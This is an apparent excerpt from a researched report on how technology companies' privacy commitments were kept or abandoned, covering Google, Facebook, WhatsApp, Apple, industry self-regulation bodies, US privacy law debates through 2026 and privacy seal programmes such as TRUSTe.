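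These commitments legally protected fair competition but did not require Google to remove the cookies. When Google abandoned its plan to remove them, the commitments were no longer needed for that purpose, and the CMA released Google from them in October 2025. All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation objected, mainly because they feared Google would change its mind again. The two British regulators had wanted rather different things, and the ICO was "disappointed" that the cookies would stay, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month*. MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments* reports that Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group that had fought the Sandbox, called the privacy case for removing the cookies "bogus".

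Google may have had reasons other than revenue for abandoning the plan. The CMA had feared that the plan would let Google keep tracking people while its rivals could not, so Google might have gained by going ahead. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025), Google's vice president for the project, blamed "divergent perspectives" in the industry and changes in technology and regulation. Five days earlier, a US federal court had ruled that Google illegally monopolised markets for advertising technology, which may have made it less willing to make a change that its competitors opposed.

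The case is better evidence of how easily a company can abandon its own commitment than of what keeping it would cost. Google wrote the conditions, decided whether it had met them, and dropped the commitment without a penalty. It also dropped smaller commitments. In the April 2025 announcement, Chavez said that Google planned to hide people's IP addresses from trackers in Chrome's private browsing mode by the autumn. In October, Google cancelled that feature along with most of the Sandbox, citing low adoption (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).

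In 2019, Google objected to blocking cookies on the grounds that it would drive companies to fingerprinting. *Deconstructing Google's excuses on tracking protection*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's CITP, compared this to police tolerating pickpockets for fear that they would turn to mugging, and argued that Google should act against both cookies and fingerprinting. By the spring of 2025, Google had kept cookies and lifted its ban on advertisers' use of fingerprinting.

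### Facebook's promise not to track

Facebook entered a market where every product was free, so it had to compete on something other than price. MySpace, the leading social network, made profiles public by default. Facebook at first admitted only people with a university email address and showed their profiles only to classmates and friends. Its privacy policy of December 2004, about 950 words long, included the sentence "We do not and will not use cookies to collect private information". *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019), written by a former advertising executive, traces what happened to that promise.

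Facebook first broke its privacy promises in November 2007 with Beacon, an advertising product that showed people's Facebook friends what they did on other companies' sites, such as renting a film from Blockbuster. People could decline by clicking "No, Thanks" in a pop-up. Chamath Palihapitiya, a Facebook vice president, assured the *New York Times* that Facebook received no information about people who declined. Within hours, Stefan Berteau, a security researcher, examined the traffic between a browser and Facebook's servers and found that Facebook did receive it. Facebook also received data about people who had logged out and people with no account. It confirmed this a few days later.

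The backlash was quick. Some 50,000 people signed a petition, users sued, and the retailer Overstock withdrew. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, apologised and let people turn Beacon off, and the company later closed it. Randall Rothenberg, whose trade association would soon object to Microsoft's tracking protection, cited the affair as proof that consumers regulated the internet better than governments could. Users had begun to object before Berteau published, but they could not have seen for themselves that Facebook still received the data after they clicked "No, Thanks".

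In February 2009 Facebook promised to let users vote on changes to its governing documents, including its privacy policy. Zuckerberg said this meant Facebook couldn't "just put in a new terms of service without everyone's permission". But a vote bound the company only if 30 percent of active users took part. By December 2012, when Facebook proposed to abolish the votes, 30 percent was about 300 million people. About 670,000 people voted, 88 percent of them against the plan, and Facebook went ahead with it, as its rules allowed.

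In 2010 Facebook introduced the Like button, a better means of tracking than Beacon. More than 50,000 websites added it in the first week. A browser has to contact Facebook to display the button, so Facebook can learn which page a person is reading even if they never click. For years the company said it did not use this information for advertising. In 2014 it changed its policy and began to do so, as Bloomberg's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy* recounts.

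### WhatsApp's data

When Facebook announced in February 2014 that it was buying the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion, WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum promised, "Here's what will change for you, our users: nothing". WhatsApp collected little more than phone numbers and carried no ads. Facebook told the European Commission, which was reviewing the purchase, that it had no reliable way to match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically.

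In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would give Facebook its users' phone numbers and some information about how they used the service, partly to improve ad targeting. Existing users had 30 days to object to the use of their data for ads, and people who joined later had no such choice. The following year the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it a false answer during its 2014 review of the merger. It found that Facebook's staff knew at the time that matching Facebook and WhatsApp accounts was possible. The fine was for breaking the legal duty to answer accurately in a merger review, not for letting down WhatsApp's users.

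European privacy regulators also intervened. In 2018, WhatsApp promised the ICO not to share British users' data with Facebook until it could do so lawfully. In the United States, privacy groups complained to the FTC, which brought no case over the change.

### What the law punishes

In April 2014 Jessica Rich, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, warned Facebook and WhatsApp that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still bind it after the sale. The companies would need each user's explicit consent to use data in a way that contradicted the promises under which WhatsApp had collected it. For data not yet collected, she recommended only that they let users opt out of a change or at least make clear that users could stop using the service.

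That difference let companies abandon most of these promises legally. The FTC had made the distinction ten years earlier, in a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course. The company had promised not to rent out customers' details, rented them anyway, and then rewrote its policy to permit it. The FTC treated breaking the promise as deceptive and applying the new policy to old data as unfair. Gateway had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar case against Vitagene, a genetic testing company, and in 2024 it warned AI companies not to loosen their data policies by quietly amending their terms.

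None of this stops a company from announcing that it will collect more data starting next month. New data is often enough for advertising, because browsing records go stale. In Miller and Skiera's study, the average cookie lasted 279 days. If an advertising network kept its original promise for data it already held but applied weaker terms to new data, within about a year it would be working mostly with data it could use freely. Users can leave, but someone whose friends and family are all on WhatsApp gives up more by leaving than by accepting a worse policy.

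An FTC order partly limits how the company under it can change its privacy practices. Facebook's first order came after it made public, in December 2009, some information that users had set as private, including their lists of friends. The settlement, announced in November 2011, carried no fine. It prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices, required explicit consent before it shared information beyond what a user's settings allowed, and subjected it to outside privacy assessments for twenty years. The consent rule covered only sharing with others, so it did not prevent Facebook from using people's browsing for its own advertising in 2014.

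In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken the order by misleading users about their control over their data, including what their friends' apps could collect. The new order required Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally and a committee of independent directors to oversee privacy. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it left Facebook's advertising business unchanged. The penalty was less than three months of Facebook's 2018 profit, but it was still a serious deterrent compared with 2011, when the regulator had no power to fine the company.

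### Whether rivals protect promises or erode them

Srinivasan argues that Facebook kept its promise not to track people while it had rivals and dropped it once they were gone. This is nearly the opposite of the usual account, in which competition weakens privacy promises because rivals that made no such promise collect the revenue.

She draws on antitrust law, where a monopolist is a company that can raise prices or lower quality without losing its customers. Privacy was part of the quality of a free social network. Facebook tried to reduce that privacy in 2007 with Beacon, but retreated at a time when MySpace still had about twice as many users. By 2014 Facebook had more than a billion users, Google was closing its own social network, Orkut, and people who objected to tracking had no comparable network to switch to. Facebook's profits support her argument. In 2010 it made $606 million on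 revenue of $1.97 billion while still saying that it did not use Like-button data for ads, so it could afford to keep that promise.

The dates fit her account, but they also fit other explanations. Facebook went public in 2012 and then had to satisfy investors every quarter. Competition also did not prevent the worst breaches. Facebook misdescribed Beacon and exposed private lists of friends while it was still competing for users, though competition does seem to have forced the company to retreat once people found out.

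Later events also count against her argument. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta, Facebook's parent company, still held a monopoly, largely because of competition from TikTok and YouTube. The ruling is weak evidence about Facebook's market position in 2014. But if rivals were enough to protect privacy, their return should have pushed Facebook back towards its old promise, and it has not. Similarly, when WhatsApp asked users to accept new terms in 2021, millions joined Signal and Telegram, but WhatsApp postponed the deadline by three months and then went ahead.

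The two views are easier to reconcile if competition for users is separated from competition for advertisers. Facebook and MySpace competed for users, who could see a profile setting and might leave over it. Facebook and Google competed for advertisers, who wanted the data. A privacy promise that users can see and understand helps a company attract them, but any promise that restricts data makes it harder to compete for advertisers. In 2014 Facebook had weak rivals for users and a strong one for advertisers, the conditions in which one would expect a promise not to track to be least secure. Google's change in 2016 also fits, since Facebook had already begun selling ads based on tracking users by name. Two companies cannot prove the point, but the pattern suggests that the condition about rivals staying out applies mainly to rivals for the revenue a company gives up by keeping its promise.

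### Apple's App Tracking Transparency

Apple is the strongest counterexample to the claim that companies always abandon their privacy promises under commercial pressure. In June 2020 it announced that iPhone apps would have to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Facebook and much of the advertising industry objected. Apple postponed the rule, then introduced it in April 2021 under the name App Tracking Transparency. If a person refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a number that had worked rather like a cookie shared by every app.

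In most industry counts, fewer than half of the people asked said yes. Meta expected the change to reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion, or roughly 8 percent of its 2021 revenue. The change may also have helped protect users from fraud. Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) found in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* that complaints of financial fraud fell more after the change in American neighbourhoods where more people had iPhones.

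Apple's promise on tracking held up well where the phone enforced it, but not where Apple had to catch offenders. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared 1,759 British iPhone apps before and after the change. Apps could no longer read the identifier without permission, but they contained about as many pieces of tracking software as before. Some recognised devices by fingerprinting them, which Apple's rules forbid.

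Keeping the promise cost Apple little. In its 2021 financial year the iPhone brought in $192 billion of its $366 billion in revenue, and other companies bore most of the loss in advertising revenue. Apple may even have gained, since the measurement firm Branch estimated that Apple's own search ads accounted for 58 percent of the iPhone downloads that followed a click on an ad, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Apple does have some stake in tracking by other companies, because Google paid it $20 billion in 2022, mostly to be the default search engine in Safari. But search ads depend much less on tracking than most ads do.

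Apple has also made it riskier for itself to weaken its privacy promises. Zimmeck (2026), in *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings*, argues that slogans such as "Privacy. That's Apple." create expectations that the FTC can enforce. Apple would also lose sales if it broke those promises, because it uses privacy to sell phones, whereas Facebook's advertisers were never paying for privacy.

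Apple was less strict with its own advertising. France's privacy regulator fined it €8 million at the end of 2022 for turning on personalised ads in the App Store without valid consent. The French competition authority fined it €150 million in March 2025. The authority did not object to the aim of App Tracking Transparency but found Apple's method unnecessary and disproportionate. Other companies could not rely on Apple's prompt to satisfy European privacy law, so they had to show a second one. Users could refuse tracking once but had to accept it twice. The authority thought this hurt small publishers most because they had less data of their own. Italy's competition authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 for much the same reason.

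As with Chrome's cookies, these authorities objected to a company setting privacy rules for its competitors while selling ads itself. Apple replies that its own apps do not need the prompt because it does not track people across other companies' apps. In October 2025 it warned that pressure in Europe might force it to withdraw the feature there. By December it had offered the German competition authority a compromise in which its own consent request and the one it imposes on others would use similar, neutral wording.

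## Industry privacy bodies and the threat of legislation

Apple could apply App Tracking Transparency to every iPhone app because it controls the phone and the App Store. Nobody had that control over websites in the late 1990s, so an industry body could bind only the companies that chose to join, and they could usually leave at any time. The protection these bodies provided depended on how much of the industry they covered and whether their members expected Congress to act if self-regulation failed.

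### The FTC's surveys, 1998 to 2000

In 1998, FTC staff measured the industry's progress by reading what websites told their visitors, using six samples that totaled more than 1,400 sites. In the sample of 674 sites that represented all American commercial websites, 92 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent gave any notice of how they handled it. The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children, and Congress passed one four months later. The agency gave the industry more time to protect everyone else through self-regulation.

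Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran the next survey in 1999, using a random sample of heavily visited sites. The FTC surveyed sites again in early 2000, covering 335 drawn at random from those with at least 39,000 visitors a month, plus 91 of the 100 busiest. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) gives the results of all three surveys.

| Share of sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
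| Any privacy statement, random sample | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Any privacy statement, most popular sites | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| All four principles, random sample | – | 10% | 20% |
| All four principles, most popular sites | – | 22% | 42% |

The top row exaggerates how fast notices spread. The 1998 sample represented commercial websites of every size, but the later samples left out small sites, which were probably the least likely to have a lawyer. The figures for the most popular sites are easier to compare. They also rose quickly, but from a much higher starting point.

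A privacy statement could also be almost worthless. The FTC counted a single line such as "This is a Secure Order Form". For a stricter test, it checked the statements against four fair information principles, which governments in the United States, Canada and Europe had been developing since 1973:

- **Notice:** the site tells people what personal information it collects, how it uses it and whether it passes it on.
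- **Choice:** people can refuse uses that go beyond the original purpose, such as marketing.
- **Access:** people can see the information a site holds about them and correct mistakes.
- **Security:** the site takes reasonable steps to protect the information.

Only a fifth of the sites in the random sample covered all four principles, even in part. Swindle, the commissioner who opposed legislation, called the comparison with Culnan's 10 percent from the previous year "bogus", because Culnan had given credit for touching on any element of each principle and the FTC's new test demanded more. He calculated that under the closest available match to Culnan's test, the 2000 figures would be 25 percent for the random sample and 57 percent for the most popular sites. He also thought it unreasonable to mark sites down over access when a committee of 40 experts convened by the FTC had just failed to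 agree on what reasonable access meant.

Swindle was right about the comparison, and progress was faster than his colleagues suggested, but by his own figures three-quarters of the random sample still fell short. All three surveys also measured what sites wrote rather than what they did. A site could promise access and never provide it, or keep its data secure without saying so.

### The request for a law and the reversal

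In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to issue a report asking Congress for a general online privacy law. The law would require commercial websites aimed at consumers to follow all four principles, and an agency would write the detailed rules. The commissioners were less divided than they appeared from the vote, since four of the five wanted some kind of law. Leary, in *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, agreed that some legislation was appropriate but thought clear notice alone would be enough in most cases.

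At a Senate committee hearing three days after the report came out, most members appeared interested in at least setting standards for notices, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*. CBS News was less sure that Congress was serious. By April 2001 the mood had changed. Moore (2001), in *Congress Takes a More Thoughtful Turn On Privacy Law*, recalled that a national law had "seemed inevitable" a couple of months earlier, but the new Bush administration disliked regulation.

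The FTC changed course that October under its new chairman, Timothy Muris. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) said it was too soon to conclude that anyone could design a workable law. He cited the trouble with bank privacy notices and argued that a law limited to the internet made little sense when companies collected even more data offline. He also argued that the internet's slowing growth made it more important to know what a law would cost. "At this time, we need more law enforcement, not more laws," he said, promising to spend 50 percent more on privacy and to enforce the commitments companies had already made.

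In the same speech, however, Muris proposed a new rule creating a national do-not-call list, because people who wanted telemarketers to leave them alone had to rely on a voluntary list run by the marketers' own trade association or ask each company separately. The FTC opened the national list in 2003. People notice a phone call during dinner far more readily than an advertising network's cookie, which may help explain why a binding rule replaced the voluntary scheme for telemarketing but not the one for online advertising.

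Privacy groups and some of Muris's fellow commissioners replied that having no law would penalise companies that had already adopted fair practices, according to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*. Free riders would still avoid the cost of those practices.

### Four industry bodies

While the FTC was deciding whether to ask for a law, companies founded several organisations to show that none was needed. Gellman and Dixon (2011) traced what happened to these organisations in *Many Failures*, a history published by the advocacy group World Privacy Forum.

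| Body | Founded | In Washington at the time | Members | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | June 1997 | FTC workshop on companies that sell personal records | 14 | Closed in September 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | First FTC survey and the children's privacy law | More than 60, about 30 by 2011 | Little sign of activity after 2001 |
| Network Advertising Initiative | November 1999 | FTC workshop on online profiling | 12, down to 2 by 2002 | Revived in 2008 |
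| Privacy Leadership Initiative | June 2000 | FTC's request for a general law the month before | Large companies including IBM and Ford | Handed over its work in mid-2002 |

The Individual Reference Services Group found a clever way to discourage free riders. Its members, including Equifax, Experian and LexisNexis, sold information that identified people or helped to find them. They agreed to restrict sales of nonpublic information and to supply it to other companies in the same business only if those companies followed the same rules. A company that stayed out risked losing its suppliers. In December 1997, the FTC recommended that Congress give the group a chance to show that its rules worked, though it noted that people still had no way to check the public records these companies held about them.

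When the group closed, it said that the 1999 statute on bank privacy now regulated this information. Gellman and Dixon call that explanation deceptive, arguing that the statute covered financial institutions and the group's members were not. This is too harsh, because the FTC's rules under the statute restricted the sale of names, addresses and Social Security numbers taken from credit files, an important source for the members. The group had thought the rules serious enough to challenge in court. It lost in April 2001, and companies had to comply from July. Still, the statute did not cover public records or information from many other sources, so some of what the members sold was no longer under any rule once the group closed.

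The Online Privacy Alliance and the Privacy Leadership Initiative did less. Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner, set up the alliance, which wrote short guidelines for privacy policies and cited the growing number of sites with such policies as proof that self-regulation worked. The Privacy Leadership Initiative mainly paid for advertising. In 2001 it announced a campaign costing $30 million to $40 million to show people how to protect their own privacy. The initiative lasted about two years, and by 2008 its web address led to an unrelated article about microwave popcorn and lung disease.

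The Network Advertising Initiative mattered most for tracking because its members were the companies that did it. Even at the start, its 12 members were a fraction of the networks that targeted ads by browsing history. After membership fell to two, it admitted associate members, which did not have to comply fully with its code. By 2006 they outnumbered the full members. The code required audits, but Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had carried them out. After the FTC took up targeted advertising again, several companies joined or said they would. In 2008 the initiative drafted a new code and sought public comment, which it had never done with the first.

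### What the timing can show

The founding dates are good evidence that industry created these bodies because of the threat of legislation. Two were announced at FTC workshops, and a third appeared a month after the agency asked for a law.

The closing dates are harder to interpret because so much else happened in 2001. The dot-com boom had ended, and several advertising networks had merged or shut down, so the Network Advertising Initiative would have lost members whatever Congress did. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress was busy with security. It is also unclear when companies stopped expecting a law. Moore saw the threat fading in April, but in October, after one of the four bodies had already closed, eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation* reported that most people involved still expected Congress to vote on some kind of privacy bill, probably the following year.

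The revival in 2008 somewhat strengthens the evidence that FTC interest drove membership. The organisation grew when the FTC was interested, shrank when it was not, and grew again when the interest returned, and a repeated pattern is less likely to be a coincidence. But online advertising was also booming again by 2007, so there were more companies to recruit. A better test would follow only the networks that survived the crash and count how many stayed members.

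Gellman and Dixon also chose their cases in a way that favours their conclusion. They count any body that disappeared as a failure, although a body might close because a law had made it redundant, and they leave out TRUSTe, a privacy seal company that survived. Since its revival, the Network Advertising Initiative has lasted much longer than it did the first time. That is to be expected if the threat of legislation keeps such bodies going, since regulators and state legislatures never again lost interest for long, but it also shows that an industry body can last more than a few years.

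### Doing just enough to head off a law

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett built an economic model of this behaviour in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They had pollution in mind, but the reasoning applies equally to privacy. Companies first decide how much to do voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government decides how strict the law will be. The companies can foresee this, so they do just enough to make a campaign not worth the effort.

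Suppose a privacy law would be worth $10 million a year to users for ten years, and a campaign certain to win it would cost them $40 million (the figures are invented and ignore interest). Users would gain a net $60 million. If the industry instead offers protection worth $7 million a year, users get $70 million without campaigning. A campaign would then gain them only another $30 million for their $40 million, so they don't campaign. The industry also benefits, because it provides less than the law would have required and avoids paying lobbyists.

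The industry can offer less if campaigning is harder. If the campaign cost $90 million, protection worth slightly more than $1 million a year would prevent it. Users would be no worse off than if they had paid for the campaign, but far worse off than if a legislature had passed the law without a campaign. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for their model in records of toxic chemical releases. American companies cut their releases more where more people belonged to conservation groups, which presumably made campaigns easier to organise.

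Users lose if the industry does not keep its side of the bargain. Suppose the programme is worth $7 million a year to users and the industry drops it after two years, when they have received $14 million. A new campaign would win them $80 million over the remaining eight years and cost $40 million, leaving them with $54 million in total, $6 million less than if they had campaigned at the start. If the public has lost interest and a second campaign would cost more than $80 million, users will not attempt it and will be left with the $14 million. Users can also lose without any change in the programme if it was never worth what they thought, because they gave up the campaign for protection they did not have.

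The early Network Advertising Initiative looks like a bad deal for internet users. It is less certain that they gave up a law in exchange, since Congress might well have passed none anyway.

### Free riding in the chemical industry

No privacy programme from this period produced the data needed to measure free riding. Such data exist for the chemical industry because American law requires factories to report their toxic chemical releases whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme.

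In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. The association did not require outside inspections in the early years and did not punish members that fell short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, used government figures to compare members with other chemical companies, adjusting for plant size and the kind of chemicals made.

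King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. These companies had the most room to improve, but after the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. They concluded that without explicit sanctions, some companies had joined to improve their reputation and left the work of reducing pollution to others.

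Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later confirmed the result for pollution. They compared members' plants with similar plants owned by other companies and found that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16 percent. But in a companion study, they found that the programme made accidents much less likely. An explosion costs the factory's owner a great deal and attracts publicity, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. Online tracking is more like routine emissions, so the chemical industry's record gives little reason to expect that a privacy code without sanctions would have reduced tracking.

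Non-members may have improved partly because Responsible Care spread better methods through the whole industry, in which case comparing them with members understates the program's effect. Members were also mostly large, well-known companies, which may differ from the rest in ways that the statistics don't measure.

### The facial recognition talks

In February 2014 the US Commerce Department brought companies and privacy groups together to write a voluntary code for the commercial use of facial recognition. The Obama administration had called for a consumer privacy law two years earlier, but Congress had not passed one. The companies therefore had little to fear if the talks failed.

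In June 2015 nine privacy and consumer advocates, from organisations including the American Civil Liberties Union and the EFF, walked out of talks with industry on facial recognition. They had asked the industry to agree that a company should get people's consent before using the technology to identify them by name as they walked down a public street. No company or trade association in the talks would agree, even in this extreme case. The remaining participants published recommendations in 2016 that did not require consent.

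The industry had an argument for flexibility. A shop looking for known thieves can hardly ask for their consent, and software that sorts family photographs raises different concerns from a camera in the street. These examples explain why companies would refuse a rule requiring consent for every use, but they don't explain why companies would refuse one for strangers in the street.

The advocates may have found it easier to leave the Commerce Department's talks because they had an alternative in state law. Since 2008, Illinois had required companies to get written consent before collecting face scans and had let people sue over violations. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle such a lawsuit, and in November 2021 it announced that it was shutting down its face recognition system. It cited public concern and uncertainty about regulation, so the Illinois law was probably only part of the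 reason. Even so, the law seems to have influenced Facebook more than the talks did.

### Whether Congress should have acted in 2000

Swindle asked when self-regulation had ever ensured that every member of an industry would follow its standards. He argued that no survey result could pass that test. He said notices were spreading quickly, and people who cared about privacy could choose sites that suited them. He also warned about compliance costs. The children's privacy law had just taken effect, and one attorney estimated that it would cost her clients between $60,000 and $100,000 a year. Some small companies had stopped serving children.

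The industry's defenders also feared that a law would lock in the rules too early. In 2000 there were no app stores or ad exchanges, and Congress would have had to guess what was coming. It did make one wrong guess in 2002, when it required federal agencies to publish their privacy policies in a computer-readable form. The only format that qualified was P3P, which let a browser compare a site's policy with the user's preferences. Muris had called P3P "cutting edge" the year before. By 2010, according to Gellman and Dixon, researchers had found that large numbers of websites using P3P misrepresented their practices, and browser makers later abandoned it.

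The FTC majority had anticipated this danger. It recommended a law written in general terms that favoured no technology, with an agency to update the details. Such a law can outlast the technology of its day. The children's privacy law already worked that way, and in 2013 the FTC extended its rules to cover location data and the identifying numbers that advertising networks use. Europe's general data protection directive dated from 1995, before most people had used the web, and remained in force until 2018.

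A law passed in 2000 might have hurt users for a different reason: it could have blocked stronger state laws. The proposal most likely to pass was probably the one for better notices, which few people read. If Congress had also overridden state law, as businesses often ask it to, California's 2018 law could not have given people the right to have their data deleted.

### Privacy law since 2001

Congress has still not passed a general privacy law, and since 2018 most of the new rules have come from the states. *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) reports that nearly half the states had broad consumer privacy laws by 2026. This has changed what companies want from Congress. A federal law would have imposed new duties on them in 2000, but now it could also spare them from following many different state laws, some of them strict.

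Much of the argument in Congress has therefore been about whether a federal law should override state laws. Bipartisan proposals in 2022 and 2024 failed partly because lawmakers from California and elsewhere would not give up their states' protections (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). House Republicans introduced another bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It would let people delete their data and opt out of targeted ads, but it would replace state laws on the same subjects and would not let individuals sue.

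The bill would limit companies to collecting what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told a House hearing that this would let companies collect whatever they wanted as long as they mentioned it in a policy few people read, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Republicans at the hearing replied that businesses needed certainty and that people in states without privacy laws had no such protection.

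In September 2026 Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". The Democrats, who had opposed the bill at the hearing, won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in 2027 (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). They are unlikely to pass a bill that overrides stricter state laws, but a Democratic bill would still need a Republican president's signature.

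## Privacy seals, self-certification and who checked them

Even if Congress had passed a general privacy law, someone would still have had to check whether companies obeyed it, and outsiders rarely see what a company does with the personal data it holds. Private certifiers offered to review companies' practices on the public's behalf and award a privacy seal, a badge that a website displays to show that a certifier has approved its practices. According to an FTC attorney quoted by JD Supra, consumers often rely on these seals because they can't test a company's privacy claims themselves and trust the certifier to be expert and independent. Most consumers also have no way to test whether the certifier deserves that trust.

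### Why the worst sites may want a seal most

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. Buyers offer a price that suits an average car, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the cars left on the market get worse. Economists use the term adverse selection for this problem, in which the people most eager to make a deal are the ones the other side would least like to deal with.

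A certificate helps only if bad sellers find it hard to get. Suppose, hypothetically, that a seal costs $5,000 a year. A shop with loyal customers would gain only $3,000 from it, so it doesn't buy one. A site that sells its visitors' email addresses to spammers would gain $20,000, because the seal reassures people who would otherwise have left. If the certifier checks very little, only the site selling addresses buys the seal.

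Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, turned this reasoning into a test. Let P(seal | good) be the share of trustworthy sites that have the seal, and P(seal | bad) the share of untrustworthy ones that have it. By Bayes' rule, a visitor who sees the seal should put the chance that the site is trustworthy at

P(good | seal) = P(seal | good) × P(good) / [P(seal | good) × P(good) + P(seal | bad) × P(bad)]

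P(good | seal) is higher than P(good), the visitor's estimate before seeing the seal, only if P(seal | good) is greater than P(seal | bad). If adverse selection is strong enough that bad sites are more likely than good ones to have the seal, a sensible visitor should trust a site less for having it.

### TRUSTe

TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, began in 1997 as a non-profit co-founded by the EFF. Websites paid it up to $7,999 a year. As Edelman points out, a certifier earns a fee only when it approves a site. At first TRUSTe required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy allowed. It relied mainly on sites' self-assessments and on complaints from users. It decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Esther Dyson, another co-founder, said it lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations.

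To test the seal, Edelman needed a measure of trustworthiness that did not come from TRUSTe, so he used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company he served as an advisory board member. Its software entered a new email address in each website's sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer and looked for spyware. Edelman compared these ratings with TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million popular sites.

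| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

If the sites with a seal had been as trustworthy as the rest, about 23 of them would have failed instead of 50. The seal appeared on 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones. The gap remained after Edelman adjusted for the sites' popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

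The seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006, though the 2006 list included less popular sites. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less reputable sites then paid to share. But he applied the same recent ratings to every year, so a site that became untrustworthy after joining counted as untrustworthy from the start.

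Replying to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site it approved had first had to change something. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. That objection has some force, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answered that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. In an earlier study that did concern privacy, Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon scored 200 sites by hand and found that the policies of sites with seals allowed more invasive data collection. That finding is not conclusive, since the sites with seals may just have described their practices more candidly.

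TRUSTe also said it had expelled Gratis Internet, which promised people free gifts such as iPods, before New York's attorney general sued the company for selling 7.2 million users' details contrary to its privacy policy. But according to Edelman, TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 after users complained, and cleared it.

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had told the public that it rechecked every site with its seal once a year. It had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008 without making its clients correct privacy policies that still described it as a non-profit. It agreed to pay $200,000. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, called the problems isolated and said the company had done its reviews in most cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web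 privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies sites. The case was based on the rule against deception, which would not have covered the missed reviews if TRUSTe had never promised to carry them out.

### BBBOnLine

The Better Business Bureau, a network of local organisations that handle complaints about businesses, started a competing privacy seal called BBBOnLine in 1998. It charged almost as much as TRUSTe, up to $7,000 a year, but its requirements were harder to meet. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen privacy rules.

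Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 in a typical group of that size. With so few sites, the difference could easily be chance. In one of his statistical models, limited to sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine sites did slightly worse than others, though that could also be chance. The data are too limited to prove that the stricter seal worked, but they show no clear adverse selection of the kind he found at TRUSTe.

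BBBOnLine's checks were slow, and it issued only 631 certificates. It stopped taking applications in 2007 and closed the following year. Both certifiers charged similar fees to the sites they judged, so these fees cannot by themselves explain why TRUSTe was less strict. They may help explain why TRUSTe survived and BBBOnLine did not, because a website has little reason to choose the stricter certifier if its customers cannot tell the seals apart.

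### The case for seals

Edelman's comparison doesn't show whether the seal made sites better or worse. People in hospital are sicker than average, but that doesn't mean hospitals make people ill. If TRUSTe really made every applicant improve something, it could have done some good even though its members remained worse than other sites, but visitors who took the seal as a sign of safety would still have been misled.

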